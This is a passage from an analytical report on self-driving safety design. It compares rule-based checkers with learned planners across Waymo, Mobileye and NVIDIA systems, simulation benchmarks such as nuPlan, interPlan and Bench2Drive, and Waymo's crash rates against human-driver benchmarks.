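The layer is only partly symbolic in Marcus's sense. A limit on braking, or on the distance to a pedestrian, is a formula about explicit objects, but reinforcement learning and generative AI are learned methods. Engineers probably wrote the limits, and learned models probably help judge whether a trajectory will break them, for instance by estimating whether someone at the kerb is about to cross. Neither post lists the rules or explains which takes precedence when a learned judgement conflicts with a written limit. If the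 written limit always takes precedence, the layer is close to the guardrails that Steven Shladover asked for, though still far from the general reasoning that Marcus wants.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. It is called independent in the August post, but according to the December post, the world decoder both generates the trajectories and outputs signals for validating them, and the system's objects and road features make onboard validation possible. The layer therefore probably depends, at least partly, on the same perception as the planner.

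Waymo uses the layer as an argument against its rivals. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety bar, given how much its taxis drive. He said that even the best AI models hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods, and that a car can't start over after an error. Axios reported no figures to support the claim.

Waymo's case against relying on a single learned network has some published support. In 2024 Waymo built a research model called EMMA, which went straight from camera images to trajectories, and found that it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing power. Co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network of this kind is an easy way to start but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Faster chips and better training may solve EMMA's problems, but Waymo's argument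 about proof would still apply, because a company that can't see inside its system would have difficulty showing that the system is safe.

Waymo has commercial reasons for making this case. Axios calls the August post a "flex" and notes that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are the companies going furthest towards single networks. The December post came soon after deadly incidents involving pets. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that a Waymo spokesperson denied the post was a response to the bad press and said the company wanted to explain how its technology differs from its competitors'. The contrast may also be smaller than Waymo suggests. In 2024, Wayve described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that could take in other kinds of sensor data, which Understanding AI thought sounded a little like Waymo's own encoder.

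### Mobileye and NVIDIA

RSS remains part of Mobileye's design. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system that combines several specialised networks with written algorithms, in which RSS covers safety principles that "don't need to be learned". *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) gives another reason for written rules. It argues that a self-driving system must crash no more often than people do on average, and must also avoid unreasonable risks. A car could crash no more often than the average person and still occasionally do something that no careful driver would do. A written rule states publicly which risks count as unreasonable.

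Mobileye also uses checkers in perception. In slides for investors, it describes a primary system that estimates, for example, where the lane is, a guardian that judges whether the estimate is right, and a fallback that makes its own estimate when the guardian rejects the first. Mobileye states that if each part fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system's error is on the order of ε².

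The combination fails in two cases. In the first, the primary is wrong and the guardian or the fallback also fails, which has a probability of at most 2ε². In the second, the primary is right, but the guardian wrongly rejects it and the fallback is wrong, which adds at most ε². The total is at most 3ε², so if each part fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails at most three times in a million.

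In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4, according to Mobileye (2026). The recommendation is based on an audit of how the company manages safety, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the checks work on the road.

The chipmaker NVIDIA puts its checks in a second driving system. In January 2026 it announced that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would use its driver-assistance software, in which a learned end-to-end system does the core driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" runs alongside. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the pairing provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The CLA is a Level 2 car, so a human supervises both systems. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* reports the same arrangement for a Level 4 car.

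In June 2026 NVIDIA described the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking and collision warning. NVIDIA commits to rules much more plainly than Waymo does. It presents the guardrails as the complement to Alpamayo, its family of learned models that reason step by step about a scene. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that chief executive Jensen Huang also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" in the company's full system. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks".

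In its announcements, NVIDIA doesn't report how often the classical system overrules the learned one, or how often it is right to do so. Kani points to the CLA's award as Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025. But Euro NCAP tests things like emergency braking and lane-keeping support, so the award is weak evidence about how well rules catch a learned planner's mistakes in city traffic.

### Mistakes that the planner and the checker share

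A checker's value depends on whether it fails when the planner does. If a planner makes one error per 100,000 miles that would cause a crash, and the checker misses 1% of those errors, the car crashes once per 10 million miles.

Now suppose that 10% of the errors come from perception that both components use. If the perception system has not detected a cyclist, the planner drives at the cyclist, and the checker finds nothing in the way. It misses all of these errors. Per million miles, the planner makes ten errors:

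- shared errors: 10 × 10% = 1, and the checker misses it;
- other errors: 10 × 90% = 9, and the checker misses 1% of them, or 0.09.

That makes 1.09 crashes per million miles, or one per 920,000 miles. A shared weakness in a tenth of the errors has made crashes about 11 times as frequent.

| Share of errors from common perception | Miles per crash if the checker misses 1% of the others | Miles per crash if it misses 0.1% |
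|---|---|---|
| none | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1% | 5 million | 9.1 million |
| 10% | 920,000 | 990,000 |
| 30% | 326,000 | 333,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Once shared errors dominate, making the checker ten times better barely helps. In the 10% case, even a perfect checker would leave one crash every million miles.

Most published arguments for redundancy start from the top row. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), for example, multiplies the failure rates of two independent sensing systems, so if each fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists reasons to doubt such arguments. The same situations may be difficult for both systems' sensors, or both systems may rely on something external, such as GPS. Fog, low sun or an oddly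 shaped trailer can affect several sensors at once.

The crashes at Uber and Cruise suggest that shared errors matter. When the Cruise taxi hit an articulated bus, a checker that used the same wrong estimate of the bus's position would have passed the trajectory, while one that used the lidar data directly might have stopped the car. In the Uber crash, a separate check that tracked any object on a converging path, whatever its type, would have had time to brake for Elaine Herzberg. But four or five well-known crashes are too small and unrepresentative a sample to estimate the share.

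*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has Mobileye co-authors, points out that perception errors lead to collisions only in critical situations, such as when a car fails to detect the vehicle in front just as that vehicle brakes. From recorded driving on German motorways, the researchers calculate that averaging a million hours between collisions would require a perception error rate below 1 in 100,000.

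The obvious remedy is to give the checker its own perception system. NVIDIA's redundant sensing partly does this. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) goes further, at least on paper, by describing two completely separate self-driving systems. This costs more, and when the two systems disagree about the road, at least one must be wrong and the car has to choose between them.

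### Needless braking

A checker can also reject good trajectories. Suppose it tests ten trajectories a second in a car that averages 25 mph. Over 100,000 miles, or 4,000 hours, it tests 144 million trajectories. If it wrongly rejects one in a million, it interferes needlessly about once every 700 miles, or 144 times for every real planner error in the example above. Successive trajectories are very similar, so false alarms would tend to come in bunches, and passengers would notice fewer but longer incidents.

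False alarms can be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Engineers therefore loosen the checks, but a looser check can miss a real danger. Uber's one-second delay before hard braking was such a compromise. Vitelli and colleagues instead accept more passive driving, which rose by 29.5% in simulation with their checker switched on, as a necessary trade-off.

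RSS has a similar problem in ordinary traffic. Suppose a car keeps the required 25.7 metres at 15 m/s, and another driver, travelling at the same speed, moves in 20 metres ahead. The gap is now 5.7 metres too short. A human driver would probably ease off the accelerator. Under the basic RSS rule, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after half a second, and about a third of a second of braking makes the gap safe again. The car therefore brakes sharply for a harmless manoeuvre, and other drivers will move in more often if it leaves a longer gap.

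*The Safety Shell* (2023) found harsher effects when it compared several safety designs in test scenarios. Interventions based on RSS needed braking of 8 m/s², roughly an emergency stop, and the car couldn't continue its trip in the tests where an object stayed in front of it. The researchers' own design, which could switch between three separate driving channels, braked that hard in only one of the tests, and then only at speeds above 10 m/s. The comparison may favor their design, both because it was their own and because the planner behind the RSS check had been given faults on purpose. But it illustrates a general weakness of checkers that can only slow the car down. Sometimes a different path is the better response, which is why SafetyNet's fallback chooses the trajectory nearest to the original one.

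### Errors that no collision check can see

A collision check compares a trajectory with the objects that the car has detected, so it will pass a trajectory along a row of parked cars with a child hidden behind one of them. RSS includes a rule about limited visibility, but engineers have to decide what might be hidden. They could require the car to be able to stop for anyone who appears five metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the speed v must then satisfy

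0.5 × v + v² / 16 = 5,

which gives 5.8 m/s, or 13 mph. The Waymo taxi that hit the child in Santa Monica was approaching at 17 mph. A car that followed this rule beside every parked vehicle would crawl through most residential streets, so someone has to write down where the rule applies (outside schools at the start of the day, for instance), and that list is never complete.

Collision checks miss some errors, such as stopping in front of a fire station or driving the wrong way down an empty street. Traffic rules in the checker can catch the wrong-way driving if the map or the perception system has the street's direction right, but they help less with errors of common sense. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. There may be plenty of room to drive past it without breaking any physical limit, and perhaps without breaking any traffic law, but a sensible driver would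 turn round or take another route.

Waymo relies on its vision-language model for such cases, and Mobileye is working on something similar. In *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Schwiger (2026) reports that chief executive Amnon Shashua described a slow reasoning layer that changes the planner's priorities, for example by making the car avoid overtaking or give way more readily. The layer never steers or brakes, and the planner continues to compute trajectories in real time.

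Shashua said the layer does not have to meet the same hardware constraints as the real-time system because it is not safety-critical. This seems reasonable while the layer only makes an already safe car more considerate. It would be harder to defend in the case of the burning vehicle, where the collision check finds no obstacle in the road and the slow layer may be the only part of the system that detects the danger.

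## Experiments comparing learned, rule-based and combined planners

Companies publish little about how often written rules improve on their networks' decisions, so most direct comparisons come from researchers working in simulation. They mainly use nuPlan, which Motional built from recorded drives, and interPlan, a harder set of scenes derived from it.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

According to Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, nuPlan's recordings cover 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, cut into 15-second scenes. In each one, the planner receives a goal, the stretches of road to follow and the positions of nearby road users over the past two seconds, and it proposes a trajectory for the next eight seconds. A standard controller and a simplified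 model of a car turn the trajectory into movement before the planner proposes the next one. Most papers report results on Val14, which has 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as left turns, lane changes and waiting for a pedestrian.

Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the benchmark's documentation, sets out how a scene gets its score:

score = collisions × road area × direction × minimum progress × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

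Every term lies between 0 and 1. The published result is the average over all scenes, usually multiplied by 100. Any of the four terms outside the brackets can wipe out a scene's score:

| Term | Zero if the car | Half if the car |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or hits several objects | hits one object, such as a traffic cone |
| Road area | has a corner more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area | (no half score) |
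| Direction | moves more than 6 m against the traffic within a second | moves 2 to 6 m against it |
| Minimum progress | covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance | (no half score) |

Suppose a car covers 80% of the distance the human driver covered, keeps to the speed limit and is never less than 0.95 seconds from a collision, but once brakes at 5 m/s², above the comfort limit. Its score is (4 + 4 + 5 + 0) / 16, or 81 points. If it also knocks over a cone, it gets 41, and if it touches a cyclist, it gets zero. One scene can change the Val14 average by at most 0.09 points, so a two-point lead could come from about 22 scenes in which one planner scored 100 and the other scored zero.

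Motional's list of the formula's terms includes none for running a red light. The formula also counts only collisions that the planner should have prevented, so if a car brakes hard for no reason and another vehicle hits it from behind, the collision term stays at 1. This favours planners with strict checkers, because the main side effect of a strict checker is needless braking.

The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car according to the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that PDM-Closed also uses to generate its proposals.

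### The rule-based winner of 2023

When Dauner and colleagues introduced PDM-Closed, it scored 92 in tests with reactive traffic. The plain Intelligent Driver Model scored about 77, and GC-PGP, a learned planner, scored 55, although it matched recorded human paths well in open-loop tests. The learned planners of the time could predict what a person would do and still drive badly, as the theory of compounding errors would suggest.

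The result is weaker evidence about learning in general, because Dauner and colleagues trained their planners on 177,435 examples, a tiny fraction of the number used in Waymo's later scaling study.

PDM-Hybrid adds a small learned network to the rule-based PDM-Closed to correct the later part of its trajectory. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which included both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The network helped in the open-loop tests but made almost no difference in closed-loop driving, where PDM-Hybrid scored 92.11 and PDM-Closed alone scored 92.12. This is probably because the planner produces a new trajectory every tenth of a second, so the car hardly ever reaches the corrected part.

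PDM-Hybrid's score of 92 is hard to improve on. In reactive traffic it got 90% of the marks for progress, which lost it about three points, and 93% of the marks for time to collision, which lost it about two. The human drivers often broke the speed limit, so a planner that obeys it can't always cover as much ground as they did. Dauner and colleagues conclude that a perfect score is practically impossible.

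### Adding rules to learned planners

In April 2026 Le Large and colleagues set the main planners side by side on Val14:

| Planner | What drives the car | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, with a learned correction | 92.77 | 92.11 |
| Diffusion Planner | learning | 89.87 | 82.38 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | learning and rules | 94.26 | 92.90 |
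| FlowDrive | learning | 91.21 | 85.37 |
| FlowDrive, refined | learning and rules | 94.81 | 92.96 |
| Gigaflow | learning | not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | rules and refined FlowDrive | 95.56 | 94.18 |

Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive imitate human driving, and their refined versions use written rules to adjust candidate trajectories and choose between them. In reactive traffic, this raises Diffusion Planner's score by 10.5 points and FlowDrive's by 7.6, which is good evidence that rules help planners that imitate human driving.

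The refined planners beat PDM-Closed, which uses no learning, by only about 0.8 points, equivalent to nine scenes in 1,118. On ordinary nuPlan scenes, rules alone therefore score nearly as high as these combinations.

Part of the rule-based advantage may come from the simulator. Diffusion Planner loses 7.5 points when the simulated traffic reacts to the car it controls, while PDM-Closed loses less than one. The reacting vehicles follow the same car-following formula that PDM-Closed is built on, so they may respond in ways that suit it. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested this by replacing the formula-driven vehicles with learned ones that behave more realistically, and the rule-based planners no longer had an advantage.

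### Learned planners that need no rules on the road

Gigaflow is the main evidence that a learned planner doesn't need rules. Apple's self-play planner scored 93.8 without training on nuPlan's recordings and without rules to correct its output. Among the combined planners in the table, only Mosaic scored higher, by 0.38 points, a difference equivalent to about four scenes.

Gigaflow's engineers also wrote rules, in the form of rewards and penalties for collisions, lane-keeping and red lights, which is one of the usual ways to build a hybrid. But those rules acted only during training. Marcus and Shladover both ask for explicit reasoning or guardrails in the system that drives. Gigaflow had neither and did about as well as the best combined planners. Xiaomi's planner, which also learned from rewards in simulation, is some evidence that planners can do well without them, since it outscored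 a replay of the human driver on nuPlan.

Planners that only imitate have come close to PDM-Closed but seem to need more help. The planner in *MDG* (2025) generates the movements of several road users together and uses no rule-based scoring. Its results are slightly lower than PDM-Closed's. Results in these experiments therefore differ less between learned and rule-based planners than between planners that practised in simulation and planners that only copied people.

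### What Mosaic's checker does, and what its second planner does

Mosaic runs PDM-Closed and the refined FlowDrive together. A shared checker rejects any trajectory that it expects to end in an at-fault collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula picks the better of those that remain. Le Large and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, in reactive traffic:

| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenes with a score of zero |
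|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own emergency brake | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| Refined FlowDrive with its own emergency brake | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check at all | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared checker | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| Refined FlowDrive with the shared checker | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with the shared checker | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The checker cut collisions from 40 to 16, but the team had switched off both planners' usual emergency brakes for the test without checks. A fairer baseline is 25, the number of collisions with those brakes on. The shared checker works at every speed, while the planners' own brakes work only below 5 m/s, and the emergency stop it triggers brakes about twice as hard. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, so some of the improvement may come from harder braking alone.

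Adding a second planner did not reduce collisions any further, as the counts of 15, 16 and 17 are too close to tell apart. It did reduce the number of scenes with a score of zero, from 23 to 17. With the refined FlowDrive alone, at least eight of the zeros had a cause other than a collision, such as getting stuck or leaving the road. With both planners, at least one did, and probably not many more. A choice between two planners seems to help mainly when one of them cannot find a good path.

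The researchers examined all 16 remaining collisions. Ten were unavoidable because the scene began during or just before a crash, or because the recording contained "ghost" objects that flickered in and out. The other vehicle was at fault in two more. The researchers attributed the last four to the checker's constant-velocity forecast and to noise in the recorded positions. If roughly the same 12 collisions occurred in every configuration, the checker cut the avoidable ones from about 13 to four.

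Mosaic also provides a rare measurement of how often two planners fail together. PDM-Closed's trajectory failed the check in 0.45% of time steps, and FlowDrive's failed in 0.37%. If these failures were independent, both would fail in about 0.0017% of steps. Both failed in 0.12%, about 70 times as often. Some of those steps had no safe trajectory, and one bad situation can last for many steps. Still, multiplying failure rates, as some arguments for redundancy do, can underestimate how often two systems fail together when they share the same view of the road.

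### Harder scenes: interPlan

The ordinary scenes leave little room for improvement, so interPlan is a better place to look for the benefits of combining planners. Mosaic scored 54.10 on its 80 scenes, against 44.05 for the refined FlowDrive, its better component. Fan and colleagues tested SAH-Drive, which switches between PDM-Closed and a diffusion model, on the same scenes:

| Ten scenes of each type | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive, refined | Mosaic | SAH-Drive |
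|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| Crashed cars in the lane | 0 | 0 | 30 | 44 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9 | 27 | 27 | 78 |
| Edging past a parked vehicle | 74 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| Pedestrian crossing unexpectedly | 54 | 78 | 86 | 47 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 68 | 65 | 64 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61 | 41 | 62 | 63 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 62 | 39 | 63 | 63 |
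| All 80 scenes | 43 | 44 | 54 | 64 |

The crashed-car scenes give the strongest evidence for combining planners. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive each scored zero in all ten, but Mosaic, which could switch between them as the scene developed, got through about three. In the roadworks scenes, Mosaic did no better than either planner alone. Its score of 18 is roughly what two good runs and eight zeros would give. Mosaic's checker and scoring formula can only choose between the trajectories they receive, so they cannot help if neither planner proposes a way round the cones.

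SAH-Drive did much better at getting past obstacles but worse with the pedestrians. Its diffusion model produces many varied trajectories, and SAH-Drive picks the best one using a copy of nuPlan's scoring formula. Fan and colleagues call PDM-Closed conservative and the diffusion model radical. The diffusion model drove for 6.7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43% in one overtaking scene.

Most of SAH-Drive's score, however, came from the learned side. It scored 62 with the diffusion model alone, 40 with the rule-based planner alone, and 64 with both. Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse in their own system. Their rule-based planner, RAD, scored 72 alone, LAD, their planner built on a small language model, scored 40, and the two together scored 74.

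These two results make it hard to say whether rules or learning is better at unusual scenes. RAD and the diffusion model can both propose a path round an obstacle, which PDM-Closed usually can't. In both systems, the combination beat its better component by only two points, equivalent to less than two scenes in 80. PDM-Closed itself has scored from 40 to 43 in these papers, so a two-point difference could easily be noise.

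Combining planners can also lower performance. On Val14's ordinary scenes, SAH-Drive scored 90, slightly below PDM-Closed's 92. When Fan and colleagues replaced its learned planner with PLUTO, which scores 78 on its own, the combination scored only 79. A system that always chose the better planner would have scored at least 92, so poor switching can cancel the benefit of including a good planner.

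SAH-Drive's interPlan score fell from 65 to 59 when its training set grew nearly tenfold. Waymo, by contrast, found that planners improve steadily with scale. SAH-Drive's network may have been too small to use the extra data, since it has only 284,000 parameters, about a third as many as the smallest in Waymo's study.

Another benchmark, Test14-Hard, is biased against PDM-Closed. Its designers chose scenes where that planner does badly, so almost any different planner can look like an improvement. PDM-Closed scored 75.19 on it, RAD scored 80.53, and SAH-Drive scored 83.

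LAD includes a language model, the component from which one might hope for common sense. At least at this size, it gained much more from information about objects in the road than from language training. Giving it the positions of stationary objects such as barriers and cones raised its score on Test14-Hard by nearly nine points. Training it on questions and answers about driving scenes and on short descriptions of the car's own actions then added about two points.

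### Starting from camera images

All of these planners receive a ready-made list of objects. Bench2Drive instead tests systems that work from sensor data, using CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. The benchmark's 220 routes cover 44 kinds of situation, and its driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

In October 2026 Hu and colleagues used it to test a layer of written formulas called CLRE. They placed it after VAD, a learned planner from 2023, without changing VAD's network. CLRE works in four steps:

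1. It starts from VAD's trajectory and from several alternatives, such as braking, accelerating or swerving, and adjusts each one to make more progress and keep further from other road users.
2. It rejects any trajectory that would bring the car within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position in the next three seconds.
3. It picks the remaining trajectory with the lowest penalty. If none remains, the car follows the middle of its route.
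4. A forward-facing radar limits the car's speed and can trigger full braking.

| | VAD alone | VAD with CLRE |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.26 | 55.89 |
| Share of route completed | 55.69% | 71.51% |
| Routes driven successfully | 20.91% | 28.64% |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 8.19 | 5.62 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in driving score is about 10 to 17 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Collisions per kilometre fell by 31%, a larger drop than in the number of collisions, because the car also drove further.

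VAD completed 46 of the 220 routes successfully without CLRE and 63 with it. The same formulas might add much less to a strong planner, which would have less room for improvement. Hu and colleagues also tried CLRE with two other learned planners, on 11 routes each. Collisions fell from 17 to 9 with one and from 20 to 5 with the other, but the second planner also covered less of its routes, 71% instead of 85%, so some of its drop in collisions may come from driving less.

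Further tests on 36 routes show this effect more clearly. When the researchers removed the formula's reward for progress, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the car finished only 15 routes instead of 22. A stopped car doesn't reach the places where it might crash, so any comparison that reports collisions without distance or completed routes can make a timid planner seem skilled.

Removing the collision test raised collisions from 10 to 17 over nearly the same distance, so the test itself helped. Removing the radar and the smoother braking that goes with it raised them from 10 to 16. Unlike the radar, the collision test relies on VAD's own predictions of where other road users will go. The radar result fits the argument that a checker should have some perception of its own, but it also means that part of CLRE's gain comes from an extra sensor.

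Hu and colleagues also ran into false alarms. Their collision test considers only the most likely future of each road user. When they tried also considering every future with a probability of at least 10%, the share of situations with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11% to 23%, so they kept the looser test.

CLRE isn't ready for a real car, because the simulator paused for the roughly 0.23 seconds that VAD and CLRE together took to make each decision. A car at 17 mph travels about 1.8 metres in that time.

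### What the scores leave out

nuPlan's planners start with the positions, sizes and speeds of other road users, which separate software worked out from the recordings afterwards. A planner in nuPlan can't mistake a pedestrian for a bicycle or misjudge where a bus ends, as Uber's and Cruise's software did. Many of the critics' examples are failures of recognition, such as Marcus's person with a stop sign and Cummings's snow-covered lane marking. The nuPlan results say almost nothing about whether rules would fix those. Bench2Drive comes closer, but only with artificial images.

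The hybrids also have an advantage that no car has on the road, because they choose trajectories with a formula much like the one the benchmark uses to score them. Dauner and colleagues copied nuPlan's weights for PDM-Closed's scoring and left out only the terms for speed limits and minimum progress. SAH-Drive uses an efficient rewrite of nuPlan's formula. Mosaic's formula is looser, giving partial credit where nuPlan gives full credit or none, and halving or doubling two of its weights changed the result by at most 0.33 points. Mosaic's success therefore doesn't depend on finely tuned weights, but its formula still rewards the same qualities as the benchmark.

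This probably accounts for a good part of the 7 to 10 points that rules add to imitation planners. Human drivers weren't trying to maximize nuPlan's score, so a planner that copies them won't necessarily score well. Collision counts are more reliable evidence, because any sensible measure of driving would include them, and the checkers clearly reduce collisions.

Comparisons with the human driver are even weaker. A replay of the recorded human path scores 80.32 in reactive traffic and 14.76 on interPlan, where researchers placed obstacles on that path. A real driver would have steered round them. Beating the replay in those two tests therefore doesn't show that a planner drives better than a person. The replay's score of 93.53 in replayed traffic is a better reference, but even there the human loses points for speeding.

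The controller that turns a trajectory into steering and braking also affects the result. Ghosh and colleagues replaced nuPlan's standard controller with a more accurate one, and LAD's score on Val14 rose from 78.40 to 82.47 with no change to its planner. This four-point gain is twice the gap between PDM-Closed and Mosaic.

Finally, the tests are short. Le Large and colleagues' run through Val14 had 166,806 time steps, or about 4.6 hours of driving, which would be 116 miles at an average of 25 mph. The scenes are more eventful than ordinary traffic, so each mile tests a planner more than a normal mile would. Even so, a planner that would crash once in 100,000 miles could easily get the same score as one that would crash once in 10 million.

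## The record of driverless taxis

The simulated tests are too short to show how often a car would cause a serious crash, but a fleet can show this if it drives far enough on real roads. Waymo's taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and their history is also the best test of the claim that progress stalled.

### How Waymo grew

Progress stalled relative to what companies promised. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them should have come true by the end of 2025, but by Brooks's count none had.

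Waymo was slow at first too. Google's fleet was on the road in 2009, but Waymo (2023) did not report on its first million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver, until February 2023. The total reached 7.1 million miles in December 2023 and 22.2 million by June 2024 (The Verge, 2024). Waymo counted 170.7 million by the end of 2025 and, in its latest figure, 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. From the first million to the latest figure, the total doubled about every five months on average, but growth has slowed in percentage terms, to 59% in the first half of 2026.

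Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo says its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in 2026. At that pace, its total would have passed 350 million miles by the end of November.

Brooks counted three cities with service at the start of 2025 and five at the end. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives 14 by September 2026. For November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives 15 metropolitan areas, presumably because they count neighbouring or partly open areas differently.

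The table sets the mileage beside what Waymo had published about its software at the time:

| Date | Driverless miles so far | What Waymo had published about its software |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | under 1 million | Neural networks do much of perception and prediction; a learned planner is a research project |
| December 2023 | 7.1 million | Research that adds a reward for avoiding collisions to imitation |
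| June 2024 | 22.2 million | In the same year, a research model that goes from camera images to trajectories |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | Networks generate the taxis' trajectories, and a checker tests them |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | Two months later, a description of simulation with reactive traffic as critical, partly for reinforcement learning |

Waymo's service grew fastest in the years when it said it was using neural networks for more of the driving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier use of learning held it back.

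The timeline is much weaker evidence that learning caused the growth. The right-hand column gives publication dates, and a company may use a method for years before describing it. Waymo had also raised $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion, and its fleet grew from around 300 cars in each of its two main markets in mid-2024 to nearly 3,900 in mid-2026. Mileage depends on how many cars a company can afford to run and where regulators let it run them. A company with a worse planner and more money might have had similar growth, at least for a while.

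A cleaner test would compare the crashes of old and new software on the same streets in the same months. Waymo's published figures pool all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. But the two editions of its safety page allow a rough check. In Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, the taxis had about 122 injury crashes in their first 170.7 million miles, or 0.71 per million. Over the next six months, in the same cities, they had about 54 in 92 million miles, or 0.59 per million. With so few crashes, an underlying rate between 0.44 and 0.77 would fit the later figure, so the improvement may be luck. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that the taxis got much worse as the fleet expanded.

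### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Waymo does this analysis itself, using crash reports that federal rules require it to file. It publishes the report identifiers, the mileage and the benchmark so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The benchmark is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. It starts from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because about 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police.

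The comparison uses crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile, for both the fleet and the benchmark. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Usually only one vehicle in a crash belongs to the company's fleet, so a benchmark in crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

The latest results run to June 2026:

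| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| an airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| an injury, in a collision with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| an injury, in a collision with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
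| an injury, with one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives. The intervals treat the benchmark as exact, which is nearly true because it rests on billions of miles. Three serious crashes, for example, are compatible with an underlying average of 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by the human figure of 58 gives 1% to 15%, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo calculates its own intervals slightly differently.

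These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, which could be larger. Changing the assumptions would show how much the result depends on them.

Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human benchmark falls from 1,024 injury crashes to about 700, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Keeping the correction but leaving out San Francisco lowers the reduction slightly more, to 73% for the other four cities together. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the benchmark's injury crashes, because the human rate there is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the reduction is 65%.

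The serious-injury count includes only crashes whose severity is confirmed by a police report. When Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown. The count was three in the December 2025 edition and still three after another 100 million miles, during which the benchmark rose by about 20. Waymo may have had an unusually safe half-year, or some reports may not have arrived. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

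None of these changes comes close to removing the advantage. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data wouldn't count an untouched vehicle either. If a taxi stopped abruptly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the table would not include the collision.

The table's least favorable row for Waymo is rear-end crashes, which make up 48% of its injury crashes and 17% of the benchmark's. One explanation is that the taxis avoid most other kinds of crash but can't stop other people from driving into them. Another is that they brake when a human wouldn't, an expected side effect of a strict checker. The figures include crashes regardless of fault and don't distinguish between these explanations. The taxis still have about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers do, so any needless braking hasn't made them worse than people on this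 measure.

Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the national rate that RAND used for its 275-million-mile calculation, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles, and a fleet that was somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous than average could easily have the same number.

### The peer-reviewed studies and the outside critics

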